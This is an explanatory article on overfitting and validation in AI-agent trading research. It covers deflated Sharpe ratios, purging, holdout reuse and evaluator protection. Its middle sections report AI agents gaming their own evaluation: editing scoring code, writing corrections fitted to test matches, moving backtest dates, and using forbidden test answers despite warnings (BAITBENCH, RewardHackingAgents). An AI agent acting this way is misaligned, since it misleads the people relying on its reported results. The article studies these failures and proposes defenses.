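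The list also omits trials inherited from past research, which CXO Advisory, an investment research site, points out are hard to account for. RSI is one of the agent's features because traders have used it for decades, and nobody recorded the indicators they tried and abandoned. Tests on data from before 2017 don't bias a result for 2017–2021. But many people also tested strategies on data from 2017–2021, and a language model may have been trained on reports of which ones did well. The agent's first proposal may therefore reflect thousands of backtests missing from the list.

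Gencay's experiment with a human trader's rules has a similar gap. It applies the weekly system that Gencay trades with to a gold fund and counts it as a single trial. The system made 34% in 2007–2016 and then lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold gained 257%. Gencay calls the earlier period the system's "development decade", so any versions rejected during development should have counted as trials too.

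The formula is an approximation for large N and doesn't work for a single trial. With N equal to 1, it includes Z(0), which is minus infinity, and one Sharpe ratio has no spread to measure. Gencay writes that the threshold "collapses" to the benchmark, meaning zero. Zero is correct because a single worthless strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero, but a programmer has to add it as a separate rule.

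### Putting the threshold inside the search

Most researchers apply the correction after the search is over. In the follow-up, Gencay made the agent's program update the threshold after every trial and accept a strategy only if it exceeded the current threshold. If the best strategy fell below the final threshold, the program reported that it could not certify any strategy.

Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 ended without a discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The rule changed what the program reported, but the held-out results were no better with it than without it, and the confidence intervals included zero in both groups. The rule could also save time, since a version that stopped once the threshold had stayed above the best result for several trials reached the same outcome after 8 or 9 trials instead of 100.

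A weakness of the moving threshold is that mediocre trials can lower it. Suppose an agent has made 20 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.50. The bracket in the formula is 1.90, so the threshold is 0.95. The agent adds 20 strategies whose Sharpe ratios all equal the average of the first 20. The bracket rises to 2.19, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35, and the threshold drops to 0.76. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 would have failed the first threshold but passes the second.

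Gencay calls this variance dilution and proves that, to a first approximation, adding an average trial lowers the threshold once the list has more than a few entries. An agent can cause this unintentionally, since many agents produce small variations on old ideas. Gencay proposes either setting a minimum for the spread before the search begins or never letting the threshold fall. Both remedies worked in a test designed to trigger the problem. Grouping similar trials would also help, because the 20 average strategies would count as fewer if they were near-copies.

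### Held-out years that the models may have read about

Gencay held the 2022–2025 prices out of the search, but the paper doesn't discuss whether the models' training data covered those years. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and Claude Sonnet 5 came out later, so the training data for both could cover much of the held-out period.

If the models memorized information about those years, it would more likely have helped their strategies than hurt them, so the failures are still informative. Memorization is a greater concern for the five runs that made money in 2022–2025, because it might have steered a model towards styles that had done well.

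The list of companies was also chosen with hindsight. Gencay started from a current list, with only eight companies that left the market during the period, so most firms that collapsed are missing. This makes a strategy that buys shares after a fall look better than it was, because shares that never recovered are less likely to be on the list. The effect should be larger in 2017–2021 than in 2022–2025, because companies in the earlier period had more time to fail before the list was drawn up. This difference may explain some of the drop from 1.69 to 0.18.

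### Failing the test does not rule out an edge

Gencay concludes that none of the agent's strategies is yet distinguishable from luck. For the best one, this conclusion depends on the test used. If 102 independent worthless strategies had the same spread of Sharpe ratios as the agent's, the best would have about a 2% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. This calculation uses the Šidák correction, which López de Prado and Lewis describe as the basis of an alternative method, and it would reject luck at the usual 5% level.

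The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is stricter because it compares the winner with the best result that luck alone would produce on average, and requires a further margin for the winner's measurement error. In effect, it tests whether the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above 1.21. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 would usually fail, even though it would be valuable to most investors.

So selection among 102 trials may not be the main reason the agent's best strategy did so poorly later. A change in the market, the missing companies or the model's knowledge of 2017–2021 could each have contributed, and adjusting for the number of trials doesn't correct for any of them. Chance in the held-out years may also have contributed.

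With short records, the correction can reject nearly every strategy. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 days of test data and counted 545 trials, many of which measured forecasting accuracy rather than trading profit. One strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, to pass. Hardly any real strategy reaches that level, so failing mostly shows that 139 days are too few.

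## Agents that raise the score without improving the strategy

An agent can also raise its score by changing the scoring code, reading data it should not see, or exploiting a gap in the scoring rule. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense. It depends on what the agent can access, so correcting for the number of trials doesn't detect it.

### Autoresearch on trading backtests

In March 2026 Karpathy published "autoresearch", the loop he had used to improve a small language model. It keeps each change that raises the score and undoes the others.

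Nunchi's *auto-researchtrading* soon applied this approach to perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire, on three cryptocurrencies. The project started from a simple momentum strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.7. After 103 experiments without human help, it reported a Sharpe ratio of about 21 and losses of no more than 0.3% from any peak.

All 103 experiments used the same nine months, July 2024 to March 2025, and Nunchi reports no result for any other period. Septryana, in *Karpathy's Autoresearch Pattern*, pointed out the lack of a test on other data, called the assumed trading costs optimistic and concluded that the result "screams overfitting". Luck alone would not usually produce a ratio as high as 21. The formula for the best of many worthless strategies gives an expected best ratio of about 2.9 for 103 independent attempts on nine months of data. Versions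 that build on one another can score higher, but a ratio of 21 also suggests an error in the simulation, such as trades at prices nobody could have obtained.

A strategy can also escape a penalty in the scoring rule by making the same bets with less money. The rule subtracts the penalty from the Sharpe ratio when a strategy trades more than 500 times its capital in a year. Halving every position halves the amount traded but leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, because the average return and the standard deviation both halve.

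Nunchi's agent reduced its position sizes, along with making some other changes, between experiments 86 and 102. The score rose by 0.78, but only 0.14 of that came from a higher Sharpe ratio. The rest came from the penalty disappearing. Nunchi lists the smaller positions as a discovery that added 0.6 to the Sharpe ratio. An investor who put in more money to make up for the smaller positions would trade as much as before. The effect on the final score was small, and Nunchi describes the change openly.

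*Findings*, a developer's account from 2026, describes an agent that moved the start date of its backtest on its own to get more history. The agent, which used a Qwen model, tried more than 30 strategies on cryptocurrency prices during a two-hour search. One configuration eventually passed every threshold, and the developer stopped there. The developer doesn't claim that this configuration would work on new data, and plans to lock the dates next time.

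An agent that controls a backtest's start date can search over periods as well as strategies. Suppose a strategy returns −20%, 10%, 12% and 14% in four successive years. Its average annual return is 4% if the backtest starts in the first year and 12% if it starts in the second. *Agentic Workflows for Alpha Research* reports a similar case, in which an agent loop produced emerging-market currency strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 2.4 over a period that left out a bad stretch in 2022. The strategies also contained a look-ahead bug. The writer adds that the agent "is not malicious".

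It isn't hard to add a test after the search. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted an agent loop to economic forecasting, logged the whole search and held back some data until the search ended. Separate searches found forecasting methods that improved on an earlier study's benchmarks.

### A tennis loop that adjusted its predictions to the test matches

The most detailed account of an autoresearch loop going wrong is *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026). Oak used the loop to predict the winners of tennis matches rather than to trade, but it had the same structure as Nunchi's.

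Oak's model trained on about 245,000 matches. The loop scored each version on 942 recent matches by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing scores 0.5. The test matches came after the training matches, but the loop used them to judge every version, so they served as validation data.

| Stage | Main changes | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Start | – | 0.7454 |
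| Iteration 11 | Separate settings for men's and women's tennis, ratings by court surface | 0.7609 |
| Iteration 29 | Separate models for particular tournaments | 0.7910 |
| Iteration 33 | Fixed corrections to predictions for particular tournaments and rounds | 0.8523 |
| After Oak's repairs | Corrections removed, scoring code locked | 0.7449 |
| About 200 further iterations | New features and settings | 0.7611 |

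The agent's first changes reflected how tennis works, but the later ones suited the 942 test matches. By iteration 33 it had written 122 corrections, some of which probably affected only two or three matches. One correction could raise a predicted 40% chance of winning to 97%.

The published code changes the predictions, not the scoring formula. Oak still compares the agent's changes to rewriting the referee, because the scoring function was in the same editable file as the model. Oak's main repair was to move the scoring function to a locked file. That would not stop an agent from adding the same corrections again, because the locked function would score the corrected predictions. Oak also limited the range, average and spread of the predictions, but acknowledges that these limits catch only crude manipulation. Testing on new matches would expose the corrections, because there is no reason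 to expect an adjustment fitted to two results in one year to work in the next.

In trading, the equivalent is a strategy that contains a list of dates on which to buy or stay out. A locked backtest would run it normally and report a large profit.

The first round of corrections raised the score by 0.0212, more than the first eleven iterations combined. Oak therefore suggests pausing a loop when one improvement is more than three times the recent average. This rule would probably have caught the corrections, but it would have missed the start of the problem in iterations 16 to 21, when the agent began fitting narrow groups of test matches and its average gain was about the same as in the honest phase.

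### Tampering with the scoring code

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents interfere with an evaluator they can edit. The tasks were ordinary machine learning: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The benchmark compares the score reported in the agent's workspace with a reference score. When the evaluator is locked, the reference comes from an untouched copy outside the workspace. The benchmark also checks whether the scoring file has changed and logs which data files the training program opens.

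Mismatched scores alone don't prove tampering. A control agent that changed nothing still produced a mismatch in 11 of 240 unprotected runs.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks to establish what was possible. They then told ordinary agents to improve the score, without suggesting tampering.

| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted use of test data succeeds | Ordinary agents compromise the result |
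|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring code locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scoring code and the test data needed separate protections, because restricting access to one did nothing to protect the other. The ordinary agents changed the evaluator in half of their runs but never opened the test data during training.

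The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old, and any edit to the scoring file counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been mistakes. The rate was also exactly 50% for both models, and the experiment used two agent designs equally often, so one design may have edited the file every time and the other never. The results for the protections are more useful because locking a file works the same way for any model.

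### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also find a shortcut without changing the evaluator. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a read-only evaluator and three artificial prediction tasks. Each task contained a shortcut that could raise the score on public test data but failed on a hidden set.

In one task, the training and test data shared entities such as customers, so an agent could look up a customer's past values. In another, every test row had near-copies with the same answer in the training data. In the last task, the labels were random, so no model could do better than 50% on new data except by luck.

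Near-copies are common in trading data. For example, 30-day returns starting on Monday and Tuesday share 29 days. If a program assigns dates to training and test data at random, a model can score well by copying the answer from a neighbouring date in the training data.

Half of the runs included a warning about leakage, duplication and entity overlap, with an instruction for the agent to discard any gain that seemed to depend on them. Two language models then judged whether each submission was reward hacking.

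| Agent | Hacking rate without warning | Hacking rate with warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning clearly helped with GPT-5.4 and helped somewhat with Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

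The rate without the warning overstates misconduct. The judges counted any submission that scored well through the shortcut, even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent there. An analyst who received customer numbers and wanted the smallest error would normally use them. With the warning, the same submission breaks an explicit rule, so the 54.0% rate is more troubling. Some of those agents may not have noticed the shortcut, but in 59% of the 681 runs that both judges counted as hacking, the agent's notes identified the shortcut or questioned the method.

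Sometimes the warning changed only the agents' notes, and they still submitted the shortcut. Prasad and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which an agent took the shortcut both with and without the warning. With the warning, the share of notes that called the method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

The task with random labels is the most like a market, where most of the data is noise, and it had the lowest hacking rate, 16.3%. But the judges were lenient on this task. Agents often read the test answers, against their instructions, and used them to compare models. The judges counted this as hacking only if it affected the final submission and its hidden score. In a trading search, comparing models this way would be a serious fault because it favours lucky candidates.

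Prasad and colleagues also ran Karpathy's original autoresearch task with five agents and found no cheating, even after telling the agents that funding depended on the results. There were only a few runs, but they show that a loop with a fixed metric doesn't always lead to hacking. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the task's strict instructions and experiment log helped prevent it.

None of these percentages is an estimate for trading agents, but two features of trading probably make the problem worse. First, honest improvements are small and hard to find. In BAITBENCH, the hacking rate was higher when data was scarce, at 71% with 100 rows and 48% with 100,000. Second, trading loops run for many steps. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studied agents that optimised programs, and counted cases in which the visible score improved but performance on hidden tasks did not.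 The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. That count includes ordinary overfitting, so it doesn't measure deliberate exploitation.

### Enforced rules and written rules

In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) tested four models on trading research. The models read reports from Chinese brokers and wrote programs that ranked Chinese shares. Over seven rounds, they received backtest results for 2022–2023 only. A fixed rule then used those years to select signals, and a separate program scored the selected signals on 2024–2025. Zhang and colleagues state which restrictions the system enforced and which were only instructions to the agents.

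| Rule | Enforced by | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Do not change the market data or reports | System | Files confirmed read-only |
| Do not interfere with the final scorer | System | Scorer confirmed offline and read-only |
| Do not use future data in a signal | System | 210 of 3,897 candidates broke the rule |
| Do not read market data for 2024–2025 | Instruction | No such command in the logs |
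| Do not use the internet | Instruction | No searches, downloads or installations in the logs |
| Do not use the scoring settings for tuning | Instruction | One read, of information already in the prompts |

The agents seem to have followed the rules across 28 runs. But the evidence that they followed the rules in the last three rows comes from searching the logs afterwards, which can miss an unusual command. Keeping the 2024–2025 prices on another machine would make this search unnecessary.

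Zhang and colleagues also disclose a gap in the enforced part. The agents could write to the folder that held the 2022–2023 backtest results, and nobody reran those backtests before the fixed rule used their results. Altered results could have changed which signals the rule selected, but they could not have directly changed the 2024–2025 scores, because the scorer recompiled and reran each signal's code.

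In 19 of the 28 runs, the selected signals had a Sharpe ratio of at least 2 in 2024–2025 after removing the effects of common investment styles. Signals from the first round alone met that threshold in 12 runs. So the later rounds seem to have found something that lasted beyond 2022–2023, unless the models had read about 2024–2025 in training, which Zhang and colleagues consider possible.

The profits may still be too small to cover trading costs, which the scoring ignores. In a separate simulation that only bought shares, the models' portfolios beat the market by 6.6% to 10.1% a year. A cost of 0.1% per trade reduced that margin to between −0.5% and 1.7%.

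### Telling exploitation from overfitting and honest error

A high score followed by poor results on new data could come from exploitation, overfitting or an honest mistake. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent accessed, what instructions it was given and what it reported.

An agent can overfit using only the scores from permitted backtests, so if it edited the evaluator or opened held-out data, overfitting can't be the whole explanation. But access alone doesn't show whether the agent exploited the test or made an error. In Report2Alpha-Bench, all 210 faulty candidates came from one run by the model Muse Spark 1.3, and all of them read a day's closing price before the close. A cheating agent would want the same data, but this model had applied a filter meant for the previous day's data to the current day. Its own check at the end of the run also found the problem,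 which fits a mistake better than an attempt to deceive.

Whether an agent disobeyed depends on its instructions. The developer in *Findings* had not fixed the start date, so moving it was a poor research choice but not disobedience. Oak's agent was allowed to edit the file where it put the corrections. Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, had forbidden using the test answers in every run.

The agent's report shows whether the user had a fair chance to notice that the score rose without the strategy improving. If Oak's agent had written that its gains came from corrections to particular tournaments, a reader could have discounted them immediately. Reports are weaker evidence of intent, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its choices.

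The cause of a spurious profit matters more for repairs than for deciding whether to invest, since the backtest gives no good reason to expect a profit in any of these cases. A bug requires correcting the code, and overfitting calls for fewer trials or new data. Exploitation means that the agent had access it should not have had, and the next agent will have it too unless someone removes it.

The cause of a spurious profit also affects how much of the agent's other work to trust. A reversed sort in one strategy doesn't affect the others, but if an agent changed the evaluator at experiment 40, every later comparison is suspect, including those that led it to reject good ideas. An agent that broke an explicit rule also deserves closer checking in its other projects, but if the rules allowed the change, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the loop.

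### Protecting the evaluator

The safest arrangement is to run the evaluator as a separate program that the agent can start but not edit. The strategy sends orders to the evaluator, which calculates the profit. Making the scoring file read-only is not enough if the strategy runs in the same process, as it does in freeCodeCamp's example. The evaluator should also control the dates, trading costs and list of shares, since changing any of them changes the score.

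Held-out prices should be stored where the agent's tools cannot read them. During the backtest, the evaluator can also limit the strategy to the prices available at each step. Nunchi's program does this by supplying the latest 500 hourly prices. But it stores the downloaded data in an ordinary folder on the user's computer, and its rule against editing the backtest is only a written instruction. Limiting the agent to approved operations, as AQuA does, blocks more ways around these safeguards.

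Before trusting a result, someone should copy the final strategy into a clean installation and recompute the score there. In RewardHackingAgents, locking the evaluator and recomputing the score made typical runs 25–31% longer, which is acceptable for a two-minute backtest. Recomputing the score exposes an altered scoring formula, but it would not have exposed Oak's corrections. They were part of the model, so a clean evaluator would have produced the same 0.8523.

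Access logs help explain a suspicious score, provided the agent can't edit them. Atinafu and Cohen recorded file access from inside the training program. They acknowledge that this can miss files opened by other programs it starts, so they recommend logging by the operating system instead.

Asking agents to check their own work is easy but unreliable. Prasad and colleagues had agents label each experiment as valid or invalid and explain why. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced hacking by 17 to 19 percentage points in some tests on GPU code, but it had no consistent benefit on other algorithms and sometimes increased hacking.

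## Held-out data: how to split it and how often to use it

Hiding held-out prices from an agent accomplishes little if the researcher splits the data badly or gives the agent a held-out score after every revision.

EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) describes how the company Everesteer measured the effect of a bad split on agents that trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Everesteer gave the agents historical data with the dates and contract names removed. The agents had to rank the contracts by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 trading days. Their score was a form of information coefficient, the correlation between the predicted order and the actual one. Everesteer then compared each validation score with a score on private test periods.

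| Validation days | Runs | Validation score minus private-test score |
|---|---:|---|
| Chosen at random | 28 | above 0.2 in 26 runs |
| In chronological order | 115 | median of −0.009 |
| With a required gap between groups of days | not reported | never above 0.049 |

An error of 0.2 is enormous on a scale where AQuA's selected signals typically reach about 0.03.

### Why neighbouring days give away the answer

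Suppose an agent ranks the contracts at the close of day 100. The correct answer depends on the returns of days 101 to 120. For a ranking made one day later, it depends on days 102 to 121. The two answers share 19 of their 20 daily returns. If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, the correlation between two 20-day returns that start d days apart is:

correlation = (20 − d) ÷ 20, for d up to 20

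That is 0.95 for adjacent days and 0.75 for days a week apart. It reaches zero only after 20 trading days.

The inputs barely change from one day to the next either. A 60-day average, for instance, replaces only one of its 60 prices each day. A model that matched a validation day to a neighbouring day in its training data and repeated that day's answer would score about 0.95 without any ability to forecast. If a program picks a fifth of all days at random for validation, 96% of those days will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

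EconoTimes doesn't say whether Everesteer assigned the kinds of split to runs at random, so the groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the overlap should produce a large error in this direction, and it is hard to think of another cause that would do so in 26 of 28 runs. The chronological result is less informative about any single run, because a median error near zero means only that the errors were not mostly in one direction. Some of the 115 scores could still have been far too high.

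According to EconoTimes, Everesteer's own benchmark finished ahead of all the agents in five controlled tests. It also won a hackathon in New York, where its simulated balance grew 94.6%, compared with 75.6% for the best agent and 33% for the median one. Everesteer ran the contest and built the winner, so this comparison deserves more caution than the one between splits.

### Purging, the embargo and walk-forward testing

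López de Prado's textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) popularized two remedies for overlap. Purging removes training days whose return periods overlap those of the test days. An embargo removes further training days to leave an extra gap.

Take 250 days of data, with 20-day returns and inputs that use the last ten days of prices. Days 101 to 140 serve as validation data, and the model trains on days before and after them. (Researchers often train on both sides so that each block of days can take a turn as validation data.)

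| Days | Use | Their returns cover days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–81 | training | 2–101 |
| 82–100 | purged | 83–120 |
| 101–140 | validation | 102–160 |
| 141–159 | purged | 142–179 |
| 160–169 | embargo | 161–189 |
| 170–250 | training | 171–270 |

Day 82 has to be dropped from the training data because its return includes day 102, which is also part of the answer for day 101. Day 81 can stay. After the validation block, day 160 is the first day whose return doesn't overlap with the validation answers. But its inputs still include prices from days 151 to 160, which helped determine the answers for the last validation days. The ten-day embargo removes this overlap. Inputs calculated from the previous 60 days of prices would need a 60-day embargo.

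In this example, purging and the embargo remove 48 of the 210 days available for training. With a simple chronological split, in which all the training days come first, only 19 days are lost. Skipping the purge also does less harm with this split, because the overlap affects only the first 19 validation days. That may explain why chronological order alone removed most of the error in Everesteer's tests.

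Walk-forward testing repeats the chronological split. The model trains on the past, makes predictions for the next block, and then trains again with that block included:

| Step | Training days | Purged | Test days |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–181 | 182–200 | 201–250 |
| 2 | 1–231 | 232–250 | 251–300 |
| 3 | 1–281 | 282–300 | 301–350 |

The three test blocks form one 150-day record, and every prediction in it comes from a model trained only on earlier data. Here the purge puts the model in the same situation as a real trader, who on day 201 cannot yet know any 20-day return that started on day 182 or later.

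The table shows the anchored form, in which training always starts on day 1. In the rolling form, the start moves forward too, so old data drops out of the training set. Someone has to choose the form and the length of each block. *Why System Validation Matters More Than Ever*, from the newsletter harbourfrontquant, criticises a trading study that used non-overlapping test periods but set their number and lengths arbitrarily, even though the reported performance depended on them. An agent that can change these settings can search over them too.

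### Why a score alone wears out held-out data

Walk-forward testing keeps later prices out of each model's training data, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the final score, revising the strategy and rerunning the test. After a few rounds, the held-out years have become validation data, even if the agent never sees their prices.

Suppose an agent has eight worthless strategies whose returns are uncorrelated and equally volatile. It submits each one and receives a Sharpe ratio for four held-out years. With a standard error of 0.5, the scores might look like this:

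| Strategy | Held-out Sharpe ratio | Agent's decision |
|---|---:|---|
| A | +0.7 | keep |
| B | −0.3 | drop |
| C | +0.2 | keep |
| D | −0.6 | drop |
| E | +0.5 | keep |
| F | −0.1 | drop |
| G | −0.8 | drop |
| H | +0.4 | keep |

The eight scores average zero. The agent now divides its money equally among the four winners, whose average Sharpe ratio is 0.45. Because their fluctuations partly cancel, the combination has half the volatility of a single strategy, so its Sharpe ratio is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90. This is higher than any of the eight scores, but the combination's expected Sharpe ratio on new data is zero.

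The effect grows quickly. The luckiest of 100 worthless strategies should reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1.27 over four years, by the formula for the best of many such strategies. If the agent combines all those with positive scores, about 50, the expected Sharpe ratio is about 2.8. Real trading rules overlap, so the growth would be slower in practice. Even so, a count of trials can understate the problem. The combination would easily pass a Deflated Sharpe Ratio test based on 101 trials, because the test corrects only for the luck in choosing a winner, and the agent built the last trial from the scores of the other 100.

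Hiding the exact scores and replying only "profit" or "loss" would not have helped, because the agent needed only to know which strategies made money.

### Answering with less information

Computer scientists have designed ways to reuse one held-out set many times while revealing less about it each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit hundreds of entries and see a public score after each. Its method reports a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, only when an entry beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

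For the eight strategies, this method can use a step of 0.5 and a starting score of zero. Strategy A scores 0.7, which beats zero by more than the step, so the agent receives a score of 0.5. None of the other seven exceeds 1.0, so the agent receives 0.5 for each of them too. It therefore can't distinguish C, E and H from the losing strategies or build the flattering combination.

The agent also can't detect real improvements smaller than the step. Raising a true Sharpe ratio from 0.6 to 0.9 would matter to an investor, but with four years of data the gain is smaller than one standard error, so a step large enough to filter out the noise would also hide this gain.

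Blum and Hardt prove that, for k entries and n held-out observations, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) when scores run from 0 to 1. With 100 entries and 1,000 trading days, that is about 0.23, ignoring a constant factor. A strategy that predicts the market's direction correctly on 52% of days can be valuable, so a bound that allows an error of 23 percentage points offers no protection. The guarantee is meant for competitions with far more data and larger differences between entries.

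*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that calculates each requested score on both the training data and the held-out data, or "holdout". If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns nothing new about the holdout. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each such correction uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the analyst can no longer use the holdout.

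This allows an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. It is poorly suited to a trading agent, because a search that rewards high backtest scores constantly produces overfitted candidates and would soon exhaust the budget. The noise also has to be large enough to hide chance patterns in the sample, which in four years of returns are as large as most real edges.

Both proofs also assume that the observations are independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Overlapping 20-day returns are far from independent, and markets change. For trading, the older and cruder rule of using the held-out data only once is therefore easier to defend.

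### A system that opens its holdout once

Zhang built a research system around this rule. Ordinary code tests the language model's hypotheses on three separate stores of data. The discovery store is for the search, the validation store is for a short list of candidates, and the holdout is for one final test. Before the first result, the program fixes the dates, trading costs, number of trials and standards for success. Changing any of these starts a new campaign.

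The program also rejects proposals that repeat an earlier idea or change only one number in it, and it accepts at most two from the same family. A budget of 50 trials therefore covers 50 reasonably distinct ideas, which avoids much of the later argument about how many trials were independent.

To move forward, a candidate must meet every condition on a list:

- It beats zero after normal trading costs, and its average profit per trade is positive.
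- It still makes money at higher costs.
- A pessimistic estimate of its average profit is positive. The program draws whole weeks at random, with repeats, to create 2,000 alternative histories, and looks at the fifth percentile of their average profits.
- It has enough trades. In the main design, it must also have no losing year during validation.

Zhang's system uses a score only to rank candidates that have already met all the conditions, so a strength in one area can't make up for a failure in another. An ordinary agent loop can let one spectacular quarter outweigh two bad years. At most three candidates go on to validation in Zhang's system, and the pessimistic estimate used there becomes stricter with more candidates. With three, the program uses the 1.7th percentile instead of the fifth.

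The program that runs the search can't open the holdout. A person has to ask for it, and the system writes a permanent receipt before reading any data, so the holdout counts as used even if the test then crashes.

The system also records every proposal, refusal, crash and result. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from its contents, so editing or removing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. This protects against quiet changes, but it can't stop a researcher from discarding the whole record and starting another unless an outsider holds a copy. Zhang has published one advance registration with its chained record and offers the full campaign records on request.

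### From a Sharpe ratio of 3.34 to 0.26

In its thirteenth run on one group of options, the language model found a rule that met every condition in the first two stages. The rule traded options that expired the same day on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. It sold a put option, which pays its buyer if the fund falls below a set price, and bought a cheaper one with a lower set price as insurance. It traded only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when it collected more than 10% of the difference between the two set prices.

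If the width is $5 per share and the seller collects $0.60, the trade earns $0.60 when the fund holds steady or rises and loses up to $4.40 when the fund falls far enough.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Period | Jan 2024 – Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 – Feb 2026 | Feb – Aug 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Profit per trade after costs, as a share of width | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
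| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule met eight of the nine conditions on the holdout and made a small profit, even at double the costs and without its best day. Zhang rejected it because it lost money in one half of the period. A loop that accepted any strategy with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have kept it.

The validation result was weaker evidence than it looked. Trades like these win often and occasionally lose a lot. If a large loss occurs once in 30 trades on average, a sequence of 43 trades will contain none about 23% of the time, and its Sharpe ratio will then look very high. The language model had also made twelve earlier runs. If any of them used the same validation months, the Sharpe ratio of 3.34 is also partly a result of selection.

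The holdout result is also uncertain. A fall in the Sharpe ratio from 3.34 to 0.26 between two half-year periods is only about one and a half standard errors, so the rule may have a modest edge that the holdout failed to confirm. Requiring a strategy to meet many conditions makes it common to reject one with a real edge. For example, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 that must make money in both halves of a six-month holdout will fail about half the time.

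When Zhang asked for the holdout, the file with the rule's exact specification had disappeared from a temporary folder. Zhang rebuilt it and checked that it reproduced the recorded discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places before opening the holdout. A careless reconstruction could have wasted the holdout on a slightly different rule. The system now saves the specification with the permanent record.

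A second strategy, on overnight S&P 500 index options, was also tested on its holdout and failed. Zhang had used that holdout under time pressure, after measuring real trading costs on a single night. The written rule now requires measuring the cost of entering a trade before using a holdout.

### Rising markets and the conditions that missed them

Separating the data into stages doesn't help much when the market moves the same way in all of them. Another of Zhang's overnight trades on the S&P 500 passed every validation condition, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27. But 56% of its validation profit came from the rise of the index, and the pessimistic estimate for the rest was negative.

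In a test of 232 simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds, four passed the discovery stage. All four used the same indicator, but they contradicted each other. Some bought after the price had fallen for 20 days, and others after it had risen for 20 days. Buying at almost any time made money in those years. Three of the rules went on to validation and failed, but they would have passed if prices had kept rising for longer. Zhang now considers each condition alongside its opposite, and for options also requires a profit after subtracting the market's effect.

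The most promising options trade failed that last requirement. It sold the same kind of insurance every day on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 629 sessions. At an assumed cost of 0.5% of the width, it earned an average of 0.56% per session in discovery and 0.72% in validation. Market direction explained 13–30% of the payoff. The rest was positive on average, but its pessimistic estimate was just below zero in both periods. Zhang estimates that the trade would meet all the original conditions only if costs stayed below a threshold somewhere between 0.5% and 1.0% of the width, but nobody had measured the actual cost.

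### Two results that passed

Zhang reports two positive results from about two dozen campaigns. One concerns the share of a company's trading done away from public exchanges, calculated from data published by the US brokerage regulator FINRA. Companies with a high share tended to have lower returns over the next 1, 5 and 20 days. The effect was 3.1 to 5.8 standard errors from zero, depending on the horizon, and had the same sign in every year from 2021 to 2026. It came mostly from the 10% of companies with the highest off-exchange share. A commercial "dark pool index" sold for the same purpose did not predict returns.

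Luck among two dozen campaigns is very unlikely to produce a result 5.8 standard errors from zero. Luck is a more plausible explanation for a result at 3.1, and the figure for 20-day returns depends on how the calculation handles their overlap. Zhang doesn't report the number of observations or any trading costs, so the result is evidence of a pattern in prices, but we can't tell from it whether anyone could profit from that pattern.

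The other result is that on days when the whole market crashed, the shares that had fallen the most tended to recover. This result met every condition, but it was not the hypothesis Zhang had registered. The campaign set out to test whether sudden moves in single shares continue, and they did not. It covered 1,945 such moves, but Zhang doesn't report how many happened on crash days or what the trades would cost. Crash days are rare and many shares fall together on each, so the number of independent cases may be small. Zhang presents both results as research findings, not as strategies.

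### The Philadelphia Fed's protocol

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applies a simpler version of the same discipline. Its method needs only four files: written instructions, an evaluator that the agent must not change, one script that it may edit, and a log of every attempt. After the search, the researcher scores the final script once on data that the agent never had.

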